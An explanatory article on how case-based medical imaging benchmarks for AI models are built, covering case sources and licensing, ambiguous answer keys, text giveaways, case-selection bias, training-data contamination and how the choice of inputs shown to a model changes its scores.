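# Case-based diagnostic questions for testing AI on medical imaging: how they are built, when their answers are ambiguous, and what they measure

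## What a case-based imaging question is

A case-based imaging question gives a reader one patient's history and scans and asks for the diagnosis. Radiology journals and teaching archives have published such cases for decades as quizzes for doctors and trainees. AI researchers now collect the same cases into benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. They use these benchmarks to test large language models, which take text, and multimodal models, which also take images.

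Case-based questions are attractive because each one comes from a real patient whose diagnosis is already known, but they are easy to build badly. A model may pick the right disease from the history without using the scan, or the scan may fit two diseases about equally well while the benchmark accepts only one. An invented case shows both problems. A 34-year-old has a cough, and a chest radiograph shows enlarged lymph nodes at both lung roots. The diagnosis is sarcoidosis, a disease of unknown cause in which small clumps of immune cells, called granulomas, form in the lungs, lymph nodes and other organs.

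### Scans, radiologists and models

Most of the images in these benchmarks are radiographs, CT scans or MRI scans. A radiograph is an ordinary X-ray, essentially a shadow of the body. Bone stops many of the rays and looks white, air-filled lung stops few and looks black, and structures along the beam's path overlap in the image. Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a stack of cross-sections, often several hundred for one chest. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and pulses of radio waves to draw a signal from the hydrogen in water and fat. The operator can change the timing of the pulses to get several series of slices that bring out different tissues.

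A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in reading scans, which roughly means noticing, describing and interpreting what they show. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2018) sets out the steps in more detail. The radiologist first searches the image, partly by noticing what looks odd to a trained eye and partly by looking for the signs that particular diseases would produce. They then examine the shape, outline and density of each abnormality to judge whether it reflects active disease. Finally, they weigh the findings against the patient's age, sex, history and test results. This produces a diagnosis or a differential diagnosis, which is a list of diseases that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. For the 34-year-old, a radiologist would notice the bulges at the lung roots, record them as enlarged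 lymph nodes on both sides, and put sarcoidosis at the top of the list.

Most mistakes happen early in this sequence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to failing to notice a visible abnormality, and 20–40% to failing to understand or report the significance of one. A question that describes the findings in words therefore skips the step where radiologists most often go wrong. The clinical history matters too, although perhaps less than expected for plain radiographs. Brady cites a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists read the same plain radiographs twice, five months apart. Their accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it. However, the set mixed normal and abnormal films, and naming a disease probably depends more on the history than spotting an abnormality does.

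In most current multimodal models, software first shrinks the scan to a size the model accepts and cuts it into a grid of small squares. A component called an image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers, in the same format as the numbers that represent pieces of text, and the model processes the picture and text together as one sequence. Shrinking the scan can remove fine detail. Shades of grey can also be lost, because a scanner may record thousands of them and an ordinary greyscale image file holds 256. A full CT stack is a lot to submit, so benchmarks commonly supply a few still pictures, called key images, instead. The case's author chose these because they show the abnormality, so part of the work of finding it is done before the model sees them.

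### The parts of a published case

Teaching cases follow a fairly stable pattern. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a case in Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's online teaching archive: a brief clinical history, a set of images (6.62 on average), a short note on each image, a summary of all the imaging findings, a teaching discussion, a final diagnosis and a differential diagnosis. In a good case, the author also describes the reference standard, which is the evidence doctors used to establish the diagnosis, such as a tissue sample or follow-up of the patient over time.

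The invented case, laid out in this way, looks as follows.

| Part | Content in the invented case | What becomes of it in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette (the short text on age, symptoms and history) | A 34-year-old with a cough | Goes to the model |
| Images | One chest radiograph | Go to the model, except in a text-only test |
| Imaging findings (a description of the scan in words) | Enlarged lymph nodes at both lung roots, equal on the two sides; clear lungs | Usually stay hidden; sometimes stand in for the image |
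| Differential diagnosis | Sarcoidosis, lymphoma, tuberculosis, lung cancer, silicosis | Supplies the wrong options |
| Final diagnosis | Sarcoidosis | Becomes the answer key |
| Reference standard | A needle sample from a node contained granulomas without dead tissue; tests for tuberculosis were negative | Stays hidden |
| Discussion | Why the author preferred sarcoidosis to lymphoma | Stays hidden |

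Authors write these parts to teach, and their editors guide them accordingly. The American College of Radiology's *Case Submission Guide* (2025), for contributors to its case-of-the-day programme, limits the text of a question to one to three sentences and allows only directly relevant history. The College wants questions to be realistic, and the note a radiologist receives with a scan request is often minimal. The guide asks for three to five diseases in the differential diagnosis, each with the best way to tell it from the disease in the case. It also asks authors to discuss whether some finding or symptom "clinched the diagnosis". This is a concern for benchmark builders, because the clinching detail may be in the vignette.

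Most of this material is public. A model's training data may already contain a case together with its answer, a problem known as contamination.

### From case to question

The builder of a multiple-choice question uses the case's final diagnosis as the answer key and takes the wrong options, or distractors, from the differential diagnosis. The 34-year-old's case becomes "Given the history and the radiograph, which diagnosis is most likely: sarcoidosis, lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system's white cells), tuberculosis, lung cancer or silicosis (a lung disease from inhaled dust)?" The usual format is single best answer, in which several options may be possible but only the most likely one counts as correct.

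Yao and colleagues built their test questions from cases whose experts had listed at least five candidate diseases. They cut longer lists to five, preferring to keep the wrong answers that a model had chosen in a trial run. They gave the model under test the clinical history and the images, but left out the written findings and the discussion because either could have revealed the answer.

An open question provides no answer options, so the model must name the disease itself. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) asked for the most specific diagnosis on a single line and prohibited explanations and statements of uncertainty. These rules make answers easier to compare, but they also prevent the model from giving a ranked list of diagnoses or abstaining (declining to give a diagnosis because the evidence does not support one), as a careful doctor might.

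The case can also arrive in stages. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), the model starts with only the history and then requests imaging examinations, so it can gain or lose marks for its choice of examinations as well as for its final diagnosis.

### What one extra symptom does

Suppose the vignette adds that the patient has "painful red nodules on the shins" as well as a cough. A doctor would recognise the nodules as probable erythema nodosum, an inflammation of the fat under the skin. Together with enlarged lymph nodes at both lung roots, they suggest Löfgren's syndrome, an acute form of sarcoidosis that typically also causes fever and sore ankles. Bernardinello, Petrarulo and colleagues (2021), in *Pulmonary Sarcoidosis*, list this syndrome among the few presentations in which doctors can diagnose sarcoidosis without a tissue sample, if they follow the patient closely. The added detail therefore nearly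 settles the diagnosis and makes the answer key easy to defend.

They also make the radiograph unnecessary for answering the question. A clinician would still need it, and the medical reference StatPearls calls chest radiography necessary for diagnosing the syndrome. But a test-taker only has to choose among five options. Sarcoidosis has the best-known link of the five with painful shin nodules in a patient who coughs, so a reader who knows this can choose it without opening the image. The nodules are a giveaway, a feature of the text or options that points to the correct answer without the image. The standard way to look for a giveaway is a text-only control, a run in which the model gets the question without its images.

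The multiple-choice list makes the giveaway stronger because it excludes most of the other plausible diagnoses. According to *Erythema Nodosum*, an article on the condition and its link with tuberculosis, doctors find no cause in 55% of cases, drugs account for about 15%, and sarcoidosis and other systemic causes such as inflammatory bowel disease share 25%. In an open question without the radiograph, sarcoidosis would be a reasonable guess, but so would many other causes, including tuberculosis. *Erythema nodosum leads to the diagnosis of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Koufakis and Gabranis, 2014) describes a woman whose first symptom of tuberculosis was these same nodules.

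Without the nodules, the history is only a cough, which fits almost any chest disease, so the reader has to use the radiograph. But the radiograph doesn't settle the diagnosis either. *Gradual shortness of breath*, a published quiz case, is similar to the invented one. Its answer section lists lymphoma and sarcoidosis as the two most likely diagnoses, with lung cancer and tuberculosis also possible. The chest radiograph had no feature that allowed a definite diagnosis, and doctors often need a biopsy to tell lymphoma from sarcoidosis.

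Sarcoidosis is still the best answer, but it is not certain. The review *Differential diagnosis of pulmonary sarcoidosis* reports that only 3.8% of lymphomas first appear with symmetrical enlargement of the lymph nodes at both lung roots, a pattern characteristic of sarcoidosis. This figure is the share of lymphoma patients who have the sign. The chance that a patient with the sign has lymphoma also depends on how common each disease is. Even a tissue sample leaves some doubt. The American Thoracic Society's *Diagnosis and Detection of Sarcoidosis* (2020) describes the diagnosis as "never fully secure" because there is no universally accepted measure of when each of its criteria has been met. Grutters (2023), in *Establishing a Diagnosis of Pulmonary Sarcoidosis*, attributes the doubt to the need to exclude every other cause, which nobody can do with complete confidence.

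A model that answers "lymphoma" to this version is wrong about the patient, since the needle sample pointed to sarcoidosis. But the model was not given the needle sample result, and a radiologist with the same radiograph could not have ruled out lymphoma.

The usual advice on writing questions does not resolve this. The ACR tells question writers to avoid cases that leave the diagnosis in doubt and to reconsider any option that someone could dispute. The builder could comply by restoring the nodules, which would make the image unnecessary again, or by deleting lymphoma and tuberculosis, which would make the question easier. Yao and colleagues discarded questions that several text-only models all answered correctly. That filter would tend to remove the version with the nodules and keep the one whose answer is in doubt. It seems hard to have both a certain answer and a necessary image in a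 case like this, at least with one radiograph, though a CT scan might help.

### Single-finding questions and report writing

Many medical imaging benchmarks use narrower questions, such as "is there fluid around the lung?" The model has to find or name one thing in one picture, without making a diagnosis. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) built the best-known early collection, VQA-RAD, from 315 images and described it in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. They had 15 clinical trainees write questions that could be answered from the image alone and had only one correct answer. The questions are typically five to seven words long, and about half the answers are "yes" or "no". For the invented patient, such a question might be whether the nodes at the lung roots are enlarged. They are enlarged whether the cause is sarcoidosis or lymphoma,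 so the question has one correct answer even though the diagnosis is ambiguous. For the same reason, a correct answer is no evidence that the model could tell the two diseases apart.

Some studies use both types. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* combined 206 clinical cases with 500 single-image questions, divided evenly among scan type, slice plane, organ and abnormality. A single average across both types would be a poor measure of diagnostic ability.

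Report writing is broader than either. The European Society of Radiology's *Good practice for radiological reporting* (2011) divides a report into the reason for referral, the technique, the findings, a conclusion and advice. The findings should cover every abnormality and the relevant things that are absent. The conclusion should give a precise diagnosis when possible, and otherwise a ranked differential diagnosis with the evidence for and against each disease. If the history is too limited for a full interpretation, the radiologist should say so in the report. A good report on the 34-year-old could put sarcoidosis first, list lymphoma as an alternative and recommend a CT scan or a biopsy, while the answer to a single-best-answer question would include only sarcoidosis.

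### A short history

In 2018 the ImageCLEF challenge invited research groups to answer questions that software had generated from image captions. Many of those questions made little sense to a human reader, so Lau and colleagues published VQA-RAD the same year. Full cases came into use with large language models. In July 2023 a group at Osaka Metropolitan University tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 313 quizzes from the journal *Radiology*, as Morton reported in *ChatGPT tested on case-based imaging quizzes*. ChatGPT could not yet process images, so the group typed in the patients' histories and written descriptions of the scans. OpenAI added image input to ChatGPT that autumn, which let researchers submit the scans directly. In 2025 *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested five multimodal models and eight radiologists and trainees on fifty cases. Most collections from 2026 are much larger. Yao and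 colleagues drew on 8,067 Eurorad cases, and *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) took 1,089 cases from published case reports and gave the model each patient's history and images over several rounds.

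## Choosing the cases

Test builders take cases from teaching archives, journal quizzes, examination-style questions and unpublished hospital records. The source affects how much readers can trust the answer key and whether the case may have been in a model's training data.

### Teaching archives

Radiologists and researchers anywhere can submit a case to Eurorad, and its editorial board reviews each one before publication, as Yao and colleagues describe. The review may involve few people, since in the case-review system of the European Society of Radiology (ESR), a section editor usually consults one reviewer before deciding, according to ESR's *Guidelines for Section Editors*. One reviewer will probably catch a wrong diagnosis but may not notice that a second diagnosis was also defensible. A Eurorad case has no separate section for the proof of the diagnosis, so the builder has to search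 the discussion for it. The licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, lets anyone copy and adapt the cases for non-commercial use if they credit the source and release their own version on the same terms. Yao and colleagues also had Eurorad's permission to use the cases.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) runs a similar archive, the RSNA Case Collection. It accepts cases from members and non-members and peer-reviews them. Under RSNA's *Author Guidelines*, each case covers one patient and one diagnosis. For the standard quiz, the author must explain why the final diagnosis is right and why two or three alternatives are wrong. A question writer can use these alternatives as distractors and the explanations to justify them. Pathology results are optional, however, so the explanation may be based only on the images. Only members and subscribers can view the whole collection.

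Radiopaedia, a free reference site that its users write and edit, has more explicit rules about proof. Under its *Case publishing guidelines*, contributors set a "diagnostic certainty slider" for each case and should include the laboratory report if the diagnosis depends on tissue. Editors may reject an unconfirmed case of a common condition if another scan or a tissue sample could usually have confirmed the diagnosis. A test builder could use the slider to keep only the most certain cases, although some older cases predate these rules.

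Radiopaedia's terms are harder to work with. Its *Creative Commons Licence* page permits copying and adaptation on much the same conditions as Eurorad's. But its *Terms of Use*, last reviewed in August 2022, add that the site is not intended as a dataset for AI research and forbid automated bulk downloading, so researchers who need many cases have to ask Radiopaedia for them.

MedPix is a free archive of teaching cases at the US National Library of Medicine. Clinicians contribute the cases, and the case form has a line for how they confirmed the diagnosis. The confirmation may be a biopsy or only the typical look of the images, so anyone building questions from the archive should read that line for each case. They should also check whether they may redistribute the images, because free access does not by itself give them that right.

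### Journal quizzes and examinations

The 313 cases in the early GPT-4 test from Osaka came from "Diagnosis Please", a quiz in the journal *Radiology*. Radiologists write the cases. The journal publishes the history and images, invites readers to send in a diagnosis, and later prints the answer with a discussion. The discussion usually reports tissue or laboratory evidence, because it must be convincing to readers who chose a different diagnosis.

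RSNA owns the journal and restricts how test builders can use its content. According to RSNA's *Permissions and policies*, an article marked "Free" is free to read, but reusing its images or text still requires permission. Users may not train or fine-tune AI on the material or make it available to third parties. A research group that tests a model on these quizzes may therefore be unable to publish the questions, and other groups would have to rebuild the set from the journal.

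The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes the Image Challenge, a weekly question with an image, a short vignette and five answer options. The builder doesn't have to write the options, but many of the images are photographs of skin, eyes or other visible signs instead of scans. The published answer is usually brief, so the evidence behind it can be hard to judge. NEJM Group's *Terms of Use* allow personal, noncommercial use and prohibit scraping and AI training.

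Boards that certify radiologists generally keep their live questions secret, so researchers mostly test models on imitations. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, used 65 questions that radiologists with nine to ten years' experience had written to match the topics of the German board examination. The answer to such a question rests on agreement among the experts who wrote and checked it, and there may be no tissue sample from a real patient to check it against. The 65 questions were new when written, but other researchers can now access them, so a later model could have trained on them.

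### Unpublished hospital cases

Hospitals hold far more cases than any archive, and their cases include ordinary ones. Nobody has prepared them for teaching, so the builder has to remove identifying details, obtain ethical approval or an exemption, and find out what each patient had. Often the only evidence of the diagnosis is the report a radiologist wrote at the time. A benchmark that takes its answers from such reports measures agreement with the radiologist, who may have been wrong.

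Data agreements can also limit which models a researcher may test. Researchers must sign one to use MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest radiographs and reports from a Boston hospital. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that this agreement forbids sharing the data with third parties, including by sending it to a company's hosted model through an API. PhysioNet, which distributes the data, strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers can do this with models whose weights are downloadable, but it is awkward with the leading commercial models.

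Unpublished cases may still be heavily selected. The pathology benchmark in *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests diagnosis of disease from tissue under a microscope, came partly from a hospital's private library for trainees. The library's makers had picked diseases from textbooks and then looked for slides to illustrate them. Four pathologists collected views of each slide and together chose the most representative. The 50 cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* came from radiologists and trainees at several institutions, and the paper describes the set as "spectrum-biased", meaning that it deliberately favours difficult cases.

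### How selection changes the score

Journals and archives choose cases that teach something. European Radiology's *Submission Guidelines* invite authors to send "interesting and educational" case reports to Eurorad. Roentgen Ray Review's *Author Guidelines* define a case report as a single case of a condition that is uncommon, has unique imaging features or involves a novel use of imaging. The Society for Pediatric Radiology's *Unknown Case Submission Guidelines* warn that its case contest is less likely to accept a diagnosis it has already published, so even a common disease becomes harder to publish once a case of it has appeared.

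The ACR wants typical presentations of common diseases as well as uncommon ones. It also asks for "Aunt Minnies", radiologists' name for images so characteristic that an experienced reader recognises the disease at once. An Aunt Minnie of a rare disease could be easier for a model than an atypical pneumonia, so a set full of rare diseases is not necessarily hard.

The mix of body parts also differs from that in clinical practice. Chest radiographs are among the most common imaging examinations worldwide, but chest imaging makes up only 9.6% of the Eurorad cases that Yao and colleagues collected, compared with 22.0% for the abdomen and 16.0% for the brain and nervous system.

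A case also needs a known answer. The European Society of Urogenital Radiology's *Case Submission Guidelines* ask for confirmation from tissue whenever possible, and otherwise accept follow-up or pathognomonic images, meaning images seen in only one disease. This improves the answer key but tends to leave out patients who recovered before anyone took a sample and patients whose doctors never reached a firm diagnosis. The invented 34-year-old, who had a needle sample, would be fairly easy to publish, but a similar patient whose lymph nodes shrank without treatment might never reach an archive.

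The contributor usually picks the images after learning the diagnosis. Someone who knows that a patient has sarcoidosis will naturally choose the image in which the lymph nodes stand out, and may leave out a slice with a small lung nodule that would have made a colleague think of cancer. The same urogenital society asks for one to four images per case. Radiopaedia prefers stacks of 20 to 70 images and wants the abnormality to be easy to see.

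Because of these choices, a benchmark score can be a poor guide to accuracy in a clinic. Suppose model A is right in 90% of cases of common diseases and 40% of cases of rare ones, while model B is right in 70% and 60%. In the benchmark, 80% of cases are rare diseases and the rest are common ones, but only 5% of the clinic's patients with disease have a rare one. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in the two groups, weighted by each group's share of cases. For model A on the benchmark, this is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%.

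| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common diseases | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy on rare diseases | 40% | 60% |
| Score on the benchmark (80% rare) | 50% | 62% |
| Accuracy among the clinic's patients with disease (5% rare) | 87.5% | 69.5% |

Model B scores 12 points higher on the benchmark but 18 points lower in the clinic. If the builder reports accuracy separately for the two groups, a reader can recalculate the overall accuracy for a different mix of patients. But this only works if there are enough common cases. A 50-case benchmark with this mix would have only ten, and nine right out of ten is weak evidence for an accuracy of 90%.

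The right answer to a question can depend on the mix of cases. Suppose a radiograph fits a common disease and a rare one equally well, and the common disease is 19 times as frequent in the clinic. A doctor who always names the common disease is right 95% of the time. If the benchmark contains four patients with the rare disease for every one with the common disease, always naming the common disease scores 20%. A model could score higher by learning that journals tend to choose quiz cases with unusual answers, but that would be of little use to a patient.

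Collections of diagnosis cases contain almost no normal scans. If 600 of a clinic's 1,000 scans are normal and a model names a disease in one in five of those, it makes 120 false diagnoses. These errors would not affect its score on a benchmark in which every patient is ill. The question "which diagnosis is most likely?" also implies that there is something to find.

### Contamination

A model should learn what sarcoidosis looks like from its training data. But if the data also include the test patient's case and diagnosis, the model can answer from memory, and its score will overstate how well it would do with a new patient. Exposure does not guarantee recall, though. Eurorad is public, and the best model Yao and colleagues tested still reached only 57.2% on their filtered questions.

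An archive's rules do not reliably keep its cases out of training data. Writing as Radiopaedia's community director, Drjermy complained in *Copyright infringement*, a post on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, that a dataset there had been scraped from Radiopaedia without permission. Anyone who trained a model on that dataset would have used Radiopaedia cases, perhaps without knowing it.

One test for contamination compares a model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data end. A clear drop on the newer cases suggests that the model memorized some of the older ones. Finding enough new cases is difficult. Suppose a model gets 60% of 300 older cases right and 50% of 40 newer ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4/300 + 0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8.4 percentage points.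 The 95% confidence interval for the ten-point drop then runs from about −6 to +26 points, so the result is compatible with no contamination. A monthly quiz takes more than three years to produce 40 cases, by which time the model is long out of date.

The newer cases may also be harder or easier than the older ones. A case can be older than its publication date suggests if it appeared at a conference or on a teaching site first. A builder could pool new cases from several journals to get a larger sample, but would then have to match the older cases to them by journal, body part and type of scan.

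The same objection applies to comparing published with unpublished cases. Zhang and colleagues compared their private teaching library with 800 cases from 88 published atlases. For diseases that appeared in both sets, the commercial models scored 13.0 points lower on the published cases, though contamination should have raised those scores. The atlas cases had fewer images (a median of three, against five), and different people had chosen them. Differences of this kind could easily hide a modest benefit from recall, so the result doesn't rule out contamination.

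Reverse image search looks for copies of a picture on the web. RadLE reports checking its images this way and finding no duplicates. The method takes little effort and finds plain copies, but it may miss a picture that has been cropped or had its contrast changed, and it may not recognise the neighbouring slice from the same CT scan. It also cannot search behind most paywalls or in a company's private training data. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble identifying duplicates within a single library, where 3,291 image files contained 2,512 distinct pictures. They had to compare individual pixels because their software rated different views of the same tissue as almost identical.

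Tests for verbatim recall check whether a model can reproduce the text of a question. The best known in medicine is MELD, the "memorization effects Levenshtein detector", which Nori and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2023 with their tests of GPT-4 on medical examinations. The tester gives the model the first half of a question and asks it to write the rest. Software then counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the original, a measure called the Levenshtein distance. If the two match at around 95%, or about ten changes in 200 characters, the model has very probably seen the question.

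A positive result is strong evidence that the model has seen the case, but a negative result does little to rule that out. Suppose the 34-year-old's case also appeared in a review article as "a man in his thirties with a dry cough, whose swollen hilar nodes proved to be granulomatous". A model could learn the diagnosis from that sentence and still fail to complete the archive's wording. The builder may also have rewritten the vignette, so the model remembers text that no longer matches the question. Imaging vignettes are often a single sentence, which leaves little to complete, and the test does not cover the images.

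None of these tests deals with a model that looks up the answer while taking the test. Many models can now search the web, and a distinctive vignette may lead them to the published case. Farajiamiri and colleagues gave 34 models background reports compiled from Radiopaedia, and average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. None of their questions came from Radiopaedia, so most of that gain probably came from general knowledge. With questions taken from Radiopaedia, the same search could have returned the case itself. The builder should switch search off, or at least record what the model opened.

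The best protection is to publish some cases, keep comparable ones secret, and test each new model on both. A model that does much better on the published cases has probably trained on them. The comparison won't reveal this if the secret cases have also leaked, for instance because the doctors who treated a patient wrote the case up elsewhere. A developer can also gradually fit a model to the secret cases without seeing them, by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores highest on those cases.

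### Public or private cases

When a benchmark is public, other radiologists can dispute its answers, and other researchers can rerun the test or look for giveaways that the builder missed. Such checks find mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had a language model review the labels of their 800 atlas cases before a pathologist verified them. The model replaced 126 cases because the label was wrong, too general or a duplicate, and corrected the name or body site in 128 more. If a benchmark is private, only its owner can find such errors, and no one else can verify the score.

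Private cases stay unseen for longer, but to test a commercial model, the owner normally has to send the images to the company that runs it, which could keep them or train on them. A contract can forbid this, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that the company complied.

Farajiamiri and colleagues used both types. They combined 80 questions from the RSNA Case Collection with the 65 board-style questions and 24 newly written ones. They could not rule out that the RSNA questions overlapped with training data. This mix allows a comparison of old and new material, but the sets also differ in style and topic, so a performance gap between them would be hard to interpret.

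RSNA avoided this problem by splitting a single collection at random. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) started with 13,735 previously unreleased chest radiograph studies, each with its original report. Language models extracted the abnormal findings from the reports and matched them to 12 labels, such as fluid around the lung or enlarged lymph nodes. The labels mostly name findings, so the set tests a narrower skill than a case-based question does. The team drew 1,000 studies with at least one label, had three radiologists check each study, and kept the 381 for which at least two of the three fully accepted the labels.

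From these, Wei and colleagues selected 200 studies. They first took all 123 with a less common finding, then added the 77 with the most findings among the rest, because they considered rare and multiple findings the most informative for testing a model. They split each group at random, releasing 100 studies in total and keeping 100 that only RSNA uses to test models. The set is as selective as any archive, since it has no normal scans and the requirement for agreement removed many of the doubtful ones. However, both halves were selected in the same way, so a difference in a model's results between them is easier to attribute to contamination.

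With 100 studies in each half, only a large difference between a model's two scores would suggest a leak. If the model labels about half the studies correctly, the gap could reach 14 points by chance alone. GPT-4o also processed the held-back reports, though not the images, during labelling. This probably matters little if OpenAI did not keep the text. A larger held-back set would detect smaller leaks, but it would take more of radiologists' time, and no one else could check those cases.

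## Deciding what the model is shown

After choosing the cases, the builder decides how much of each one to show the model. Suppose the 34-year-old, who had only a radiograph, later had a chest CT. The builder has four main choices, and each leaves the model a different share of the radiologist's work.

| What the model receives | For the 34-year-old | What a doctor has already done | What remains for the model |
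|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette alone | Age and cough | Picked out the relevant history | Guessing from the symptoms and from how common each disease is |
| Vignette and written findings | "Enlarged lymph nodes at both lung roots; clear lungs" | Noticed and described the abnormality | Weighing the findings against the history and naming the disease |
| Vignette and key images | Two CT slices through the nodes | Found the abnormality and chosen slices that show it | Noticing it within the picture, describing it, then naming the disease |
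| Vignette and full scan | Several hundred CT slices | Little, apart from display settings | The whole search and everything after it |

A question that gives the findings in writing doesn't test whether the model can spot them, and one that gives only key images tests this only in part. A model that reads "enlarged lymph nodes at both lung roots" and answers "sarcoidosis" can interpret the description, but it might not have found the nodes itself.

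Vignettes vary widely in length. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduced RadM-Bench, a set of 720 cases. Its histories from Eurorad have a median of 39 words, and those from a Chinese hospital have a median of 76. The case reports that Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected for *MedReaMM* average 833 words and include test results. In a text that long, a laboratory value can settle the diagnosis before the model reaches the images. A very short vignette, however, may leave out something the doctors needed. The MedReaMM team had two senior physicians check that each case contained enough information to support its diagnosis, a step other builders could copy.

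The wording of a case history can also affect a model's score. When the RadM-Bench team used software to translate the hospital histories from Chinese into English, all ten models scored lower. OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.59 to 0.40 on a scale of 0 to 3, probably because the translation lost clinical detail.

### Journal quizzes in words and pictures

Osaka Metropolitan University's *Challenging Radiology Diagnostic Quizzes vs ChatGPT* (2023) reports that GPT-4, given the findings in words, correctly answered about 54% of 313 "Diagnosis Please" quizzes.

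Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro*, tested three newer models on 324 cases from the same series, again giving them histories and written findings. Claude 3 Opus named the right disease first in 54.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 41.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 33.9%. Each model also gave two alternatives, and counting those raised the scores to 62.0%, 49.4% and 41.0%.

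GPT-4o unexpectedly scored 13 points below the older GPT-4 on nearly the same cases. Sonoda and colleagues suggest that they marked answers more strictly. They rejected one answer because it did not mention that COVID-19 could have triggered the patient's blood clot. Scores from different quiz studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the cases overlap.

A comparison within one study is more useful. *Diagnostic performances of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Kurokawa, Ohizumi and colleagues, 2024) tested both models on 322 of these cases in three forms. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right.

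| What the model received | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| History alone | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| History and key images | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| History and written findings | 54.3% | 57.8% |

Adding the key images gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19 more correct answers, and adding the written findings gave it 129 more. Both models were evidently much better at connecting a description to a disease than at getting the description from an image.

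Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2023) found an even wider gap in *Comparison of the diagnostic accuracy among GPT-4 based ChatGPT, GPT-4V based ChatGPT*, which used 106 quiz cases about bones, joints and muscles. GPT-4 got 43% right from the history and written findings, while GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, got 8% right from the history and images. Neither model was tested on the history alone, so it is unclear whether the images helped GPT-4V.

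In the same study, a radiology resident (a doctor training in the specialty) scored 41% on the questions and a qualified radiologist scored 53%. Both doctors worked from the images, whereas GPT-4 had a description written by another radiologist, so the results don't show that GPT-4 read scans as well as the resident.

All of these models are now old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but comparing a reader of descriptions with a reader of images is still a problem.

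### Cleaning the written findings

Written findings usually come from the part of the case that also explains the answer. Horiuchi and colleagues took the findings from the journal's "Answer" section and removed the biopsy results, diagnoses and discussion. Sonoda and colleagues had two readers delete sentences that contained the answer.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Radiology*, which tested GPT-4 on 140 neuroradiology quizzes in 2023, removed less information. It used image captions as the findings, and some captions described tissue under the microscope or named the disease. The researchers deleted the diagnoses but kept the tissue descriptions. For the 34-year-old, this would mean hiding the word "sarcoidosis" but leaving in "granulomas without dead tissue", so the scan would hardly matter for reaching the diagnosis.

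*MedReaMM* removed more from its captions. GPT-5 rewrote each one to leave only plain facts about the image, such as the type of scan and the part of the body. Three medical students then checked for mentions of the diagnosis, remaining interpretation, and images taken after treatment. *MedReaMM* dropped any case that at least two of them flagged.

The images need the same check. One pelvic cancer case in MedThinkVQA, the Eurorad benchmark by Yao and colleagues, includes a microscope slide of the tumour. A model that answers it correctly may have read the slide instead of the scans. Horiuchi and colleagues left out such images.

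A question that includes the written findings does not test whether a model can read the image, even when the image is also supplied. *ModaLens* (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about findings. Accuracy was 93.1% with the report and the image, and 91.3% with the report alone.

### Seven combinations of the same case

The options in a multiple-choice question also give the model information. *Diagnostic accuracy and consistency of ChatGPT-4o in radiology* (2025) separated their effect from that of the history and the image. The researchers took 129 public cases from the NEJM Image Challenge and the RSNA Case Collection, each with one still image, a history and five options. They submitted every combination of the three to GPT-4o through three accounts. Nine radiology residents, in three groups, answered the same cases, and each group saw one combination.

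| What the reader received | GPT-4o | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 20.7% | Not tested |
| Image only | 19.9% | Not tested |
| Image and options | 61.2% | 63.0% |
| History and options | 75.5% | 42.9% |
| Image, history and options | 80.9% | 71.6% |

The paper concludes that the model's ability to read images was limited, and that the image gave no effective benefit once the model had the history and options. The results are more favourable to the model than that. The options alone gave no advantage over guessing, which is right 20% of the time with five options. Adding the image raised accuracy to 61.2%, a gain of about 40 points. The 19.9% accuracy with the image alone was also well above chance, because without options the model had to name the disease itself, and a random guess would almost never be right.

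The image added only 5.4 points when the model already had the history, probably because the two often supported the same answer. That gain just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058), which is weak evidence that the true gain was zero. The value of an input depends on what the model already has, so a builder who adds inputs in only one order can easily misjudge what each one contributes.

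Residents scored 29 points higher when they had the image as well as the history and options, although different people took the two versions. The image seems to have helped them much more than it helped GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have learned more about which diseases fit a history, or these public cases may have been in its training data. The paper argues against memorisation because the model did badly with the image alone, but a model that had memorised only the text of a case would also do badly on that test.

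### MedThinkVQA

Yao and colleagues ran similar comparisons in 2026 with stronger models and more images. The 720 test questions in MedThinkVQA each have about eight images and five options, and they had already removed many questions that models could answer from text alone. Claude 4.6 Opus scored highest at 57.2%, then Gemini 3 Pro at 55.3% and GPT-5.2 at 54.9%. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 52.2%.

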